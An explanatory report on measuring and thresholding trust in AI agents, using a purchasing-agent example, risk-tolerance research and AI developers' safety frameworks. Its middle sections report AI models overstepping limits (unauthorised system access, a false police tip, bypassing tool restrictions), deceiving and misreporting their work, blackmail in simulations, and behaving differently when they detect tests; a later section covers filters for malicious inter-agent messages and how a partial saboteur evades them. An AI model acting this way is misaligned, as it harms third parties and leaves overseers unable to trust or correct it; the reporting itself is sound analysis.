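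With these settings, the firm would notice a fall to 0.80 after about 13 payments on average, and would get a false alarm about once in 630 payments. It would react more slowly than with the forgetting factor, but would suspend a good agent far less often. It would take about 80 payments to notice a fall to 0.94, but an agent at 0.94 loses the firm only £1 per payment, so the delay would cost about £80, compared with £195 for the larger fall.

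Pan and colleagues recommend sequential tests of this type for AI systems, but warn that results that depend on one another can make the simpler versions unreliable. Ten bad scans from one supplier on the same morning could set off the alarm even though the agent was working as usual. Someone still has to look at the invoices to find out what changed.

Change detection is of little use for bank details. If the agent's reliability fell from 0.999 to 0.99, the first mistake would come after about 100 changes to those details on average, or nearly a year, and it would cost £4,995. The firm can't wait for a second mistake before acting.

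### Starting the record again

When the firm does know the date of an update, it can reset the counts to zero or carry part of them over. The table shows what each choice does to the invoice record of 98 out of 100. The third column assumes that reliability has fallen to 0.80, and the last assumes that the new version makes no mistakes.

| What the firm does | Estimate after the update | Payments before it falls below 0.95 | Correct payments before it reaches 0.95 |
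|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 0.971 | 15 | 0 |
| Keeps half | 0.962 | 5 | 0 |
| Keeps a fifth | 0.936 | Already below | 6 |
| Starts again | 0.500 | Already below | 18 |

A full reset is the safest choice for a new model from a different maker. It is wasteful for a small correction, since the clerk has to check 18 payments after each reset. A firm that requires a full reset after every update might start putting off updates, including the ones that fix security holes.

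Keeping a fifth seems a sensible compromise for an ordinary new version, because the clerk then checks only the first six payments. But the fraction is a guess, as is the weight given to evidence from one task when judging another. A firm that had been through several updates could base the fraction on how much reliability changed with them. Rerunning the old invoices would be better, since it would give evidence about the new version itself.

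Some updates are meant to fix known failures. Pan and colleagues treat such an update as a repair, and would track whether failures become rarer with each repair, as engineers do with machines. If a new version is supposed to read bad scans properly, the firm might want to drop the two wrong payments from the record, but it should first test the new version on those scans.

### How fast trust should fall

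In *Human Experiments in Trust Dynamics* (2004), Catholijn Jonker and colleagues found that the trust of 238 participants rose with good experiences and fell with bad ones. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. They would have had better forecasts if they had stayed with the algorithm.

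Some designers of trust systems make trust fall faster than it rises by counting a failure more heavily than a success. The ordinary Beta estimate already does something similar for a reliable agent, because its failures are rarer and therefore more informative. After 98 correct payments out of 100, another success raises the estimate by 0.0003, while a failure lowers it by 0.0094, about 33 times as much. For an agent that is right half the time, the two steps are equal.

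Giving failures extra weight distorts the estimate. If the firm counted each wrong payment five times, the agent's record would become 98 successes and 10 failures. Its estimate would fall to 0.90, below the threshold of 0.95, and the firm would stop using an agent that earns it about £2 per invoice. Failures do cost more than successes gain, which is the usual reason given for the extra weight, but the threshold already includes that cost.

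A sharp fall in trust is easier to justify when somebody chooses the moment to misbehave, because the prospect of losing a reputation may deter them. It doesn't help once they have decided to give the reputation up. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built up through honest sales and by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through, but the buyer could not have detected the fraud from the ratings, whatever the forgetting factor. A cap on how much buyers risk would have been more useful, since the first dishonest sale was the one that mattered.

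### From testing to use

Recent evidence from AI companies shows that behaviour can shift considerably between versions and that tests can miss serious problems. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The exercises were supposed to run offline, but a configuration error left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. None of them had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

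Anthropic then recreated part of one incident as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. This time, a record from the old version would have been far too pessimistic for the new ones. Anthropic is unsure how well either figure carries over to real use, because the later models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

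Other tests showed a gap in the opposite direction. The Jerusalem Post describes earlier experiments in which models from several companies worked in a simulated office and sometimes turned to blackmail. Those models behaved more dangerously when they concluded that the situation was real. Tests may therefore make an agent look better or worse than it will be in use, and a firm can't correct for this by subtracting a margin from every result, because it can't be sure which way the gap runs. A model's statements about its situation don't settle the question either. Anthropic at first accepted its models' statements that they thought the internet was simulated, and later decided that it had relied on them too much.

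Developers can also fix the behaviour that a test measures without fixing similar behaviour, so a good score doesn't show that related problems are gone. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but newer case studies on its research blog describe agents altering records, hiding a change to a program and mislabelling a transcript.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers more ordinary work. It describes Claude models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. It also describes models that exploited a basic software flaw and worked around restrictions on data or on their own tools. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the security incidents.

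In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). On 18 July it reached a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through its form. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the tip described a sighting of someone who matched the suspect's description, although the page gave no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The tip went into the spam records and never reached detectives.

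Inventing example text for a form is harmless on a practice page but creates a false report on a live police site. The action was much the same in both places, so a record of filling in practice forms correctly would not have shown the harm the agent could do on the police site.

Another case shows even more clearly how new surroundings can make an agent's record less reliable. In one test, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. Suppose the purchasing agent has prepared hundreds of payments on a banking site that always asks "Are you sure?", and has always stopped there for the clerk's approval. If the bank removes that page, the click that used to lead to it will send the money. The agent hasn't changed, but all its past successes depended on the confirmation page.

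Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it could not complete a task as given. Search Engine Journal reports that many cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. Persistence is usually a virtue in an agent, and Castelfranchi and Falcone include it in their formula for trust. A firm that tests an agent only on jobs it can finish will count persistence as a strength and never find out where the agent stops. The firm should also give the agent invoices that nobody can properly pay, such as those without an account number, and count how often it stops and asks.

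These cases can't supply a failure rate, because the report doesn't measure how often agents act this way. Pan and colleagues give the same warning about incident reports in general, which they would use to learn what can go wrong, but not to calculate rates without knowing how much work the systems did. A buyer who used the report to lower an estimate for Claude from 0.97 to another figure would be guessing. The report also isn't a reason to prefer another maker's agent, since a company that searches its logs and publishes the results will look worse than one that doesn't.

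Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards work. It also introduced measures to detect and block such behaviour, which stopped every reported case in its tests. That result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about cases nobody has seen yet. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that the company is also extending alignment training, which teaches models to behave as intended, from coding to web search and computer use. This suggests the company does not expect good behaviour in one setting to carry over fully to another.

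The false tip also went undetected for 72 days, until Anthropic found it on 28 September, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". During that time, a record of the model's work would have shown no failure for the day it sent the tip. Forgetting factors and alarms react only to failures that somebody has noticed. If the purchasing agent enters a wrong account number, the firm may not find out until the supplier complains about unpaid invoices, and by then it may have recorded several more changes as successes. The firm would be safer leaving each change out of the count until the supplier confirms that a payment has arrived.

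## How society's tolerance of risk moves the threshold

An agent can lose permission to do a task even though nothing about it has changed. The purchasing agent is allowed to pay invoices because its estimate of 0.971 is above the threshold of 0.95. Suppose that, after a run of news stories about misdirected payments, a regulator requires firms to count every such loss twice. The loss from a wrong payment rises from £95 to £190 while the gain from a correct one stays at £5, so the threshold becomes 190/195, or 0.974. The agent would then need 16 more correct payments in a row to qualify again.

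The threshold moves with risk appetite, which is how much risk a person, organisation or society will accept for a given benefit. Risk appetite can fall only a little before the agent no longer meets the threshold, which happens once losses count for more than about 1.74 times their cost to the firm. The right multiple is hard to know. Researchers have looked for evidence of society's risk appetite in both what people do and what they say.

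### What people do and what they say

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr used people's behavior to estimate how much risk they accept, an approach economists call revealed preference. He assumed that society reaches an acceptable balance between benefits and accidental deaths by trial and error, and that the risks of established technologies reflect this balance. He compared deaths per hour of exposure for voluntary activities, such as skiing, and involuntary ones, such as living with electric power. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from a voluntary activity as from an involuntary one with the same benefit.

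Judged by the risks people already live with, a payment agent would be acceptable if it made no more mistakes than the clerks it replaced. But people may live with a risk because they have never heard of it or can't afford to move away from it, in which case their behaviour reflects ignorance or poverty more than preference.

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues measured expressed preferences by asking people to rate the risks and benefits of activities and technologies. Participants also described each risk by characteristics such as how new it was and how much control they had over it. Slovic and others found that much of how people see a risk is explained by two broad qualities, unfamiliarity and dread, which is strongest for disasters that people can't control. Nuclear power scores high on both and bicycles score low, which helps to explain why people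 demand more safety from a power station than a count of deaths would suggest.

When researchers repeated the 1978 survey with Americans nearly forty years later, the ranking of risks had hardly changed, although dread mattered more than before. Society's tolerance of a familiar risk may therefore change slowly. AI agents are new, so people may hold them to a stricter standard at first and relax it as the agents become familiar. People seem more likely to relax it for an agent that pays invoices than for one that runs a chemical plant, where they would still dread an accident after years of safe operation.

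### Bands and numerical limits

Safety regulators have to choose a level of risk even when the evidence about preferences conflicts. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three bands. For one person's annual risk of death, the boundaries are as follows:

| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
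| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

HSE rules out an activity in the top band whatever its benefits, apart from exceptional cases such as emergency crews saving lives. Risks in the bottom band usually need no further action. Risks in the middle band are "tolerable", which means people put up with them for the benefit, provided that whoever runs the activity keeps them as low as is reasonably practicable.

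A precaution counts as reasonably practicable unless it costs grossly more than it is worth. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million. Suppose a precaution cuts the yearly risk of death from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 for each of 100 people. It prevents an average of 0.009 deaths a year, which is worth £9,000. If "grossly more" means more than twice as much, the operator has to take the precaution if it costs up to £18,000 a year. This has the same effect as giving a wrong payment double weight.

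In the middle band, the standard also rises as technology improves, because HSE expects operators to review their risks when new techniques appear. The purchasing agent earns the firm about £2 per invoice. A rival agent with 99% accuracy at the same price would earn £4. The older agent would still be better than the clerk, but the firm would no longer have a good reason to use it.

These limits reflect past behaviour more than they might seem to. The consultancy Risktec reports that HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because high-risk groups already faced about that much risk. HSE admits that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, for example, the risk of death for British construction workers was about 1 in 21,000, well below 1 in 1,000. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the engineers Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises the way industry uses such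 figures. HSE calls them guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks.

Public concern often matters more than the measured risk. In 1993 four young people died while canoeing in Lyme Bay, on the south coast of England. The historical risk of death in such activities was low, and Britain normally required licences only for dangerous work such as making explosives. Ministers still asked for licensing proposals, the public supported them, and since 1996 commercial providers of certain adventure activities for young people have needed a licence. Britain's Health and Safety Executive accepts that what people tolerate changes over time and differs between societies and between peace and war.

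HSE also regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from a study of the installations on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, and HSE warns that it may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam.

Limits like these are easy to misread because their units differ. HSE's disaster limit applies to a site, while its other limits apply to a person. The aviation target of one in a billion applies to each type of catastrophic failure, per hour of flight. Certification guidance assumes that an airliner has about a hundred such failure types, which gives a total of one in 10 million per hour. Someone who flies 100 hours a year would then face a yearly risk of up to 1 in 100,000 from these failures, which falls in HSE's tolerable band.

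The same applies to an agent's error rate per task. If an agent gets one change of bank details in 1,000 wrong, a firm that makes 100 changes a year will see one mistake in a decade. If 10,000 such firms use the agent, a regulator will see 1,000 mistakes a year. Many mistakes could also happen at once. If one forged email fooled every copy of the agent on the same morning, the firms would lose about £50 million between them, although each had made a reasonable decision about a £4,995 risk. *Risk Society and AI* (2025), a position paper, makes the related argument that trustworthiness should be judged at the level of society because some risks come from the combined AI systems of many vendors.

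Regulators may also be stricter about something before people depend on it. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists a Dutch limit that is ten times stricter for new facilities than for existing ones. HSE explains a similar difference in its planning advice by saying that refusing permission for new houses beside a chemical plant costs much less than making an existing neighbourhood safer. By the same reasoning, a regulator could demand more of an agent before its launch than after thousands of firms had reorganised their accounts departments around it.

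### How safe a self-driving car has to be

Self-driving cars offer the best evidence on whether people hold a machine to a stricter standard than a person. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed people in China, and *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) added a survey in South Korea. Participants read statements such as "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died in road traffic crashes" and rated how acceptable each risk was. One group rated the risks for conventional cars and another rated them for self-driving cars. The table shows the yearly risk of death that half of each group would accept, which the researchers worked out from these ratings.

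| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 480,000 |
| Self-driving cars | 1 in 450,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Actual risk on the roads | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 5,300 |

Averaged over several levels of acceptance, participants in South Korea wanted self-driving cars to be 5.5 times as safe, and those in China wanted 4.7 times. They asked for less when the harm was smaller, with figures of 4.0 and 2.4 for injuries.

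The last row of the table gives a reason to doubt the method. The actual risk in China was about 90 times what half of the participants said they would accept from conventional cars, yet people there still drive. Liu and colleagues explain that people tolerate the higher risk to get the benefits of cars. The statements gave a death rate but no benefit, so participants had half of the information that the break-even rule requires. The ratio between the two kinds of car is probably more reliable than the absolute levels, because this omission affects both groups.

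In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 Americans how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would ride in one that was 10% safer. People who rated their own driving more highly wanted a safer car, and most people rated their driving very highly. The median participant believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

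That belief is more reasonable than it sounds, because a few bad drivers can raise the average accident rate well above a typical driver's. But people still rated themselves too highly in a second survey, which avoided this problem by asking them to rank themselves against other drivers. A more serious weakness is that the scale for the self-driving car started at the safety of an average driver, so nobody could accept anything less. Another group answered the same question about a human ride-hailing driver, and they also wanted someone much safer than average. They were clearly more accepting than the self-driving group only at the levels of 75% and 90% safer. People therefore seem to want much of this extra safety from any driver other than themselves, whether human or machine.

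People may also demand more safety from machines because they doubt the safety figures. Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a ride with either a taxi driver or a self-driving car, and described both as having the average safety of human drivers. The students found the risk of the self-driving car less acceptable. Their lower trust in its driving accounted for the difference, while their greater fear did not. Perhaps they didn't believe the car was as safe as they were told. In that case, they had lower reliability trust in the car rather than a stricter threshold for it, and a good safety record could change their minds, which it wouldn't do if they simply held machines to a higher standard.

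This matters because more people die if regulators wait for safer cars. Shariff and colleagues cite a 2017 report from RAND, an American research institute, which estimated that allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect, partly because the cars would improve faster with more data. Liu and colleagues reply that such cars would still cause many accidents, and that the public might overreact and refuse to use them. The estimate depends on people accepting the cars, so a regulator who ignored the public's tolerance of risk could save fewer lives.

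### Thresholds for AI models

Developers of the most capable AI models mostly set thresholds for what a model can do rather than how often it may fail. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open up new ones. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. In the break-even rule, crossing these thresholds increases the possible loss. The framework doesn't define how small the probability of severe harm must be.

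OpenAI's second framework, for European and Californian rules, defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage in one incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. HSE's disaster limit uses almost the same number of deaths but also includes a frequency, which OpenAI's definition lacks. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which also gives no frequency, each developer sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk and holds back a model that fails them.

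A limit on how often disasters may happen would be hard to verify. Showing with 95% confidence that a disaster happens less than once in 5,000 years would take about 15,000 years without one, if that record were the only evidence. Industries with such limits rely instead on safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes them as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

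OpenAI has changed its rules quickly. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind and was rewriting its safety rules 16 months after the last update.

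In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and continued tasks without asking for permission. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said that anything to do with safety involves "a trade-off" and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

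That decision doesn't show OpenAI had become less willing to take risks, because the model did worse than the one before it. The November requirements in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) are better evidence of a change. OpenAI now wants stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and a model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. A model that would have passed in 2025 might well fail today. The company says these requirements slow its releases.

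GPT-6.2 Astra came out the same month. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's assessment that the model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Meeting that threshold therefore calls for stronger safeguards but doesn't prevent a release. OpenAI also found that the model was about as well behaved as GPT-6 Astra on most tests but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. Unless OpenAI publishes its standard for release as a number, outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.2 exceeded it or whether it had changed.

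### Decisions reserved for people

Some rules reserve certain decisions for humans, however reliable the machine is. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

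European data protection law has a milder rule. It gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

A rule of this kind would still apply to a machine that never failed, so a threshold of 1 would misrepresent it. HSE makes a related distinction between two grounds for banning an activity. Britain banned the chemical 2-naphthylamine because it causes cancer and is extremely hard to control, so a reliable way of controlling it would weaken the case for the ban. It banned people under 18 from certain work with lead largely because of public concern, and better equipment might not reduce that concern.

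The main argument for reserving a decision for people is that somebody should answer for it. A person can explain a decision, hear an appeal and lose their job, whereas an agent can only give an explanation, which may be false. Another argument for reserving decisions about nuclear weapons is that nobody can test a machine on real nuclear crises. A claim that it decides correctly 99.9% of the time would therefore rest on simulations, and AI models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

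The argument against the rule is that it becomes more expensive as machines improve. Suppose a law required a person to make every change of bank details, and that clerks got one change in 200 wrong while the best agent got one in 1,000 wrong. Over 1,000 changes, the clerks would make four more mistakes than the agent, costing the firm about £20,000, or £20 per change. The clerk's time would add £5 per change. That seems a high price for having someone to blame, particularly if the law let the clerk approve the agent's suggestions without reading them. The same argument has little force for a decision to launch a missile, because the benefit of slightly better average accuracy is small compared with the harm from one mistake.

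Reserving a decision for humans therefore makes most sense where a mistake would be catastrophic and nobody can get good evidence that the agent is reliable, or where the people affected care about who decides as well as the result. Approving a routine invoice meets neither condition, so there is less reason to reserve it.

### Whose appetite should count

The break-even rule includes only the gains and losses of whoever applies it. Suppose each wrong payment costs suppliers £95 in delays and extra work, on top of the firm's own £95. At its present reliability, the agent earns the firm about £2.06 per invoice and costs the suppliers about £2.79. The firm has a good reason to use the agent, even though the firm and its suppliers are worse off overall. If the firm had to compensate its suppliers in full, its threshold would rise to 0.974 and it would stop using the agent without a regulator's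 order.

With a better agent, whose success rate is 0.98, the firm would earn £3 per invoice and the suppliers would lose £1.90. The total is now positive, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits favours the agent, even though the suppliers lose money for the firm's gain. The firm could solve this by compensating the suppliers in full, which would still leave it with £1.10 per invoice, but compensation can't make up for the loss of somebody's life.

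HSE contrasts two principles for such cases. A utility-based criterion adds up costs and benefits, whoever receives them. An equity-based criterion gives every individual a right to a certain level of protection, whatever the benefit to others. HSE objects that the utility criterion sets no upper limit on anyone's risk, and that the equity criterion can force decisions based on unrealistic worst cases. It therefore combines them, applying the equity criterion in its top band of risk and mostly the utility criterion in the rest. Its limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, which fits Starr's finding about involuntary risk, since workers are at least paid for the danger.

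If those who bear the risk set the threshold, they may demand too much safety. Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) argue in *Risk within Reason* that society overreacts to some risks and neglects others, and that overspending is likely when the people at risk don't share the cost of reducing it. If suppliers could choose the agent's threshold while the firm paid for all the checks, they would have no reason to accept less than perfection. Linnerooth-Bayer, in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, examines the claim that society manages risk badly and considers fairness and citizens' choices as well as economics. A public that pays more to prevent one disaster than to prevent the same number of scattered deaths may be making a mistake about probability, or it may care about how deaths are distributed. Only the mistake would justify overruling its preference.

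The self-driving surveys leave out some of the people whose tolerance for risk matters. Shariff and colleagues asked people whether they would ride in a self-driving car, a risk they could decline, but pedestrians can't decline to share the road with one. Releasing the cars early could save many lives overall and still kill some pedestrians who would otherwise have lived. In *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman (2023) treats who decides that a car is safe enough, and on what data, as the most important ethical issue in deploying one.

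With the most capable AI models, the developer largely decides how much risk is tolerable. OpenAI's safety decisions may go to an internal advisory group, overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. In a policy document, OpenAI also supports voluntary, industry-led standards and compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Developers know their models best, and OpenAI did shelve the planned release of GPT-6.1. But developers also earn the revenue from a release, while much of the harm from a cyberattack or an epidemic would fall on people who had never used the model. The process for judging the risks on Canvey Island was more public. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the risks just tolerable after improvements.

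## How well AI agents judge one another's trustworthiness

The purchasing agent may soon have to decide which other agents to trust, as well as earn trust itself. A supplier's agent might tell it that an account number has changed, or it might have to choose among several fraud-checking agents. To choose well, it has to identify the most reliable one, estimate its reliability, and judge whether that is high enough for the payment at stake. Researchers have recently tested language models on parts of this task.

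### Picking out the reliable agent

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) showed models five past multiple-choice questions with four other agents' answers, then a new question with the same agents' answers. In the harder version of the test, one agent was always right and the other three were always wrong. The models had to work out for themselves which past answers were correct.

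Training a model only to give correct answers didn't teach it to use other agents' track records. In a simpler test with two other agents, Zhou and colleagues swapped the agents' roles in the last round, so that the one with the perfect record was now wrong. A model that relied on the record should have followed that agent, but one small model's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. It seems to have compared the agents' current arguments and ignored their records. When both agents were wrong and gave no reasons, the same kind of model's accuracy fell from 73.0% to 5.4%, so it was mostly copying one of them.

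Splitting the job into two steps worked better. The model first sees only the past rounds and names the most trustworthy agent. It then sees the new question, the four answers and the name it chose, but not the past rounds. The table shows results for the harder version, in which the other agents gave answers without reasons. "Before" is the model's accuracy when it saw those answers but not the past rounds, and "after" is its accuracy with the two steps.

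| Model | MMLU-Pro: named the reliable agent | MMLU-Pro: accuracy before and after | GPQA: named the reliable agent | GPQA: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 96.7% | 70.0%, 82.2% | 52.5% | 47.5%, 67.5% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 86.7% | 71.1%, 83.3% | 40.0% | 45.0%, 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3% | 83.3%, 87.8% | 85.0% | 77.5%, 82.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.9% | 84.4%, 87.8% | 90.0% | 87.5%, 85.0% |
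| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8% | 84.4%, 97.8% | 92.5% | 87.5%, 97.5% |

Guessing would find the reliable agent 25% of the time. The two small Qwen models had extra training for the task but still did badly on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, probably because they didn't know the subjects well enough to tell which past answers were right. The GPQA test had only 40 questions, so a score of 40% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 55%.

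Recognising the reliable agent usually improved the final answer. On GPQA, Qwen 3-8B answered 12 of 16 questions correctly when it had named the right agent and 8 of 24 when it hadn't. But some models made poor use of what they had found. GPT-5-mini scored 87.8% on MMLU-Pro, although it could have scored 98.9% by copying the agent it named, since the reliable agent never made a mistake.

But copying a reliable agent is also risky. When Zhou and colleagues made the reliable agent answer incorrectly in the last round, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on GPQA fell to 35.0%, compared with 90.0% when it works alone. Five correct answers out of five give an average estimate of 6/7, or 0.86, for the other agent's accuracy. This is below Gemini's own 90.0%, so Gemini had reason to lean towards its own answer when the two disagreed. GPT-5-mini was more independent, and its accuracy fell only from 85.0% to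 75.0%.

These results show that large models can rank other agents, but the ranking was easy. One agent was always right and three were always wrong, so a model that could confidently answer a single past question could identify the good one. A firm choosing between agents that succeed 97% and 90% of the time would learn little from five rounds, however capable the model it used to assess them.

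### What models say about trust

A model can also become more trusting without any evidence. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, had two copies of the same model talk to each other, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. They tried to build trust through small talk, scripted conversations, and instructions that described a long collaboration. They then measured it in three ways:

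- The model answered 18 questions adapted from a psychological scale for close relationships, such as whether its partner was dependable.
- It chose how much of $10, $1,000 or $100,000 to invest with its partner.
- It heard its partner argue against its opinion, on questions such as whether the Moon has an atmosphere, and could change its mind.

All the trust-building methods made the models easier to persuade, even though the arguments stayed the same. GPT-4o and Gemini also reported more trust in their partners. Investments rose mainly for Gemini, and DeepSeek invested less after trust-building when the sums were large.

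The three measures gave different results about which methods worked. Small talk combined with instructions about a past relationship ranked highest on persuasion and lowest on investment. Across all the variants, correlations between different kinds of measure ranged from weak to strongly negative. Buyl and colleagues conclude that asking models whether they trust each other may be misleading, much as people's answers about AI systems poorly predict whether they use them.

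Persuasion is an imperfect measure of trust, since a friendly conversation may just make a model more agreeable. But a fraudster could exploit either trust or agreeableness. If a few pleasant messages make the purchasing agent more likely to accept a false claim, its trust depends on something anyone can fake.

### Reading trust from inside a model

Researchers can look at what happens inside a model instead of asking it. He, Dai and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *To trust or not to trust* to filter the messages agents send one another, scoring each message on six dimensions: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and quality of language. These dimensions describe the message rather than the sender's ability, benevolence and integrity.

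The scores come from attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh the words it has read when computing what comes next. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads in each, and every head assigns its own weights. For each head, He and colleagues combine the weights on the message's words and average the result over the layers, which gives 32 numbers. They assembled more than 20,000 messages, each with one known fault or none, and used them to fit a logistic regression for each dimension. Each regression is a simple formula that turns the 32 numbers into a probability that the message has the corresponding fault. The system blocks the message if any of the six probabilities is above its threshold.

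In tests with four kinds of attack, the system caught between 77% and 90% of malicious messages. GPT-4o, when asked to rate the messages, caught between 50% and 68%. The system also flagged 7% to 10% of messages on questions that the agents had solved correctly without an attack. In one test, an attacker who altered messages between agents succeeded 94.6% of the time without the filter and 23.5% with it.

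The comparison with GPT-4o favours the attention method, which was trained on thousands of labelled examples. Even so, it shows that useful information about a message can be present in a model's internal state but may be missing from its answers.

The thresholds are less suitable for a firm. He and colleagues choose each one to maximise the share of faulty messages caught, plus the share of good ones accepted, minus the two error rates. If D is the share of faulty messages caught and A is the share of good ones blocked, the sum is

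D + (1 − A) − A − (1 − D) = 2(D − A).

The rule therefore gives the two error rates equal weight, however serious the consequences of each error. For the purchasing agent, blocking a genuine request wastes a few minutes, while accepting a forged one could cost £4,995, so the agent should block requests far more readily than the rule would. A forged request can also be clear, relevant and well written, and the system's check of doubtful facts through Google won't show who owns the bank account.

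The system also keeps a record for each agent and removes any agent with more than 80% of its recent messages flagged. In the tests, this removed every malicious agent and no honest ones. But an agent that sabotaged half its messages would usually have fewer than half its messages flagged, so it would stay. The rule works best against agents that are nearly always malicious, which are also the easiest to catch.

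Another line of work examines how a model represents the idea of trust. In a pilot study, *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o a series of conversations between a professor and a student. The model described trust growing as the student did good work and weakening when he missed a deadline, but it also described the professor making a request that the professor hadn't made.

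Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, then looked inside GPT-J-6B, an older open model. They used 100 one-line stories in which Katherine trusts her colleague Alice and 100 in which she doesn't. The average difference between the model's internal activity on the two sets is a list of 4,096 numbers, which they treat as the direction of "trust". They did the same for concepts from five human theories of trust, such as competence and honesty, and compared directions by cosine similarity. For two directions u and v, this is

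(u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

| Theory | Average similarity to "trust" |
|---|---|
| Castelfranchi and Falcone | 0.73 |
| Marsh | 0.70 |
| McAllister | 0.67 |
| McKnight | 0.66 |
| Mayer | 0.45 |

Confidence scored 0.92 and competence 0.85, while benevolence scored −0.14 and risk −0.85. Mayer's theory, which defines trust as a willingness to take risks, scored low because of risk and benevolence. Without those two words, its average would be 0.72, almost the same as Castelfranchi and Falcone's. The ranking therefore depends heavily on which words the researchers took from each theory.

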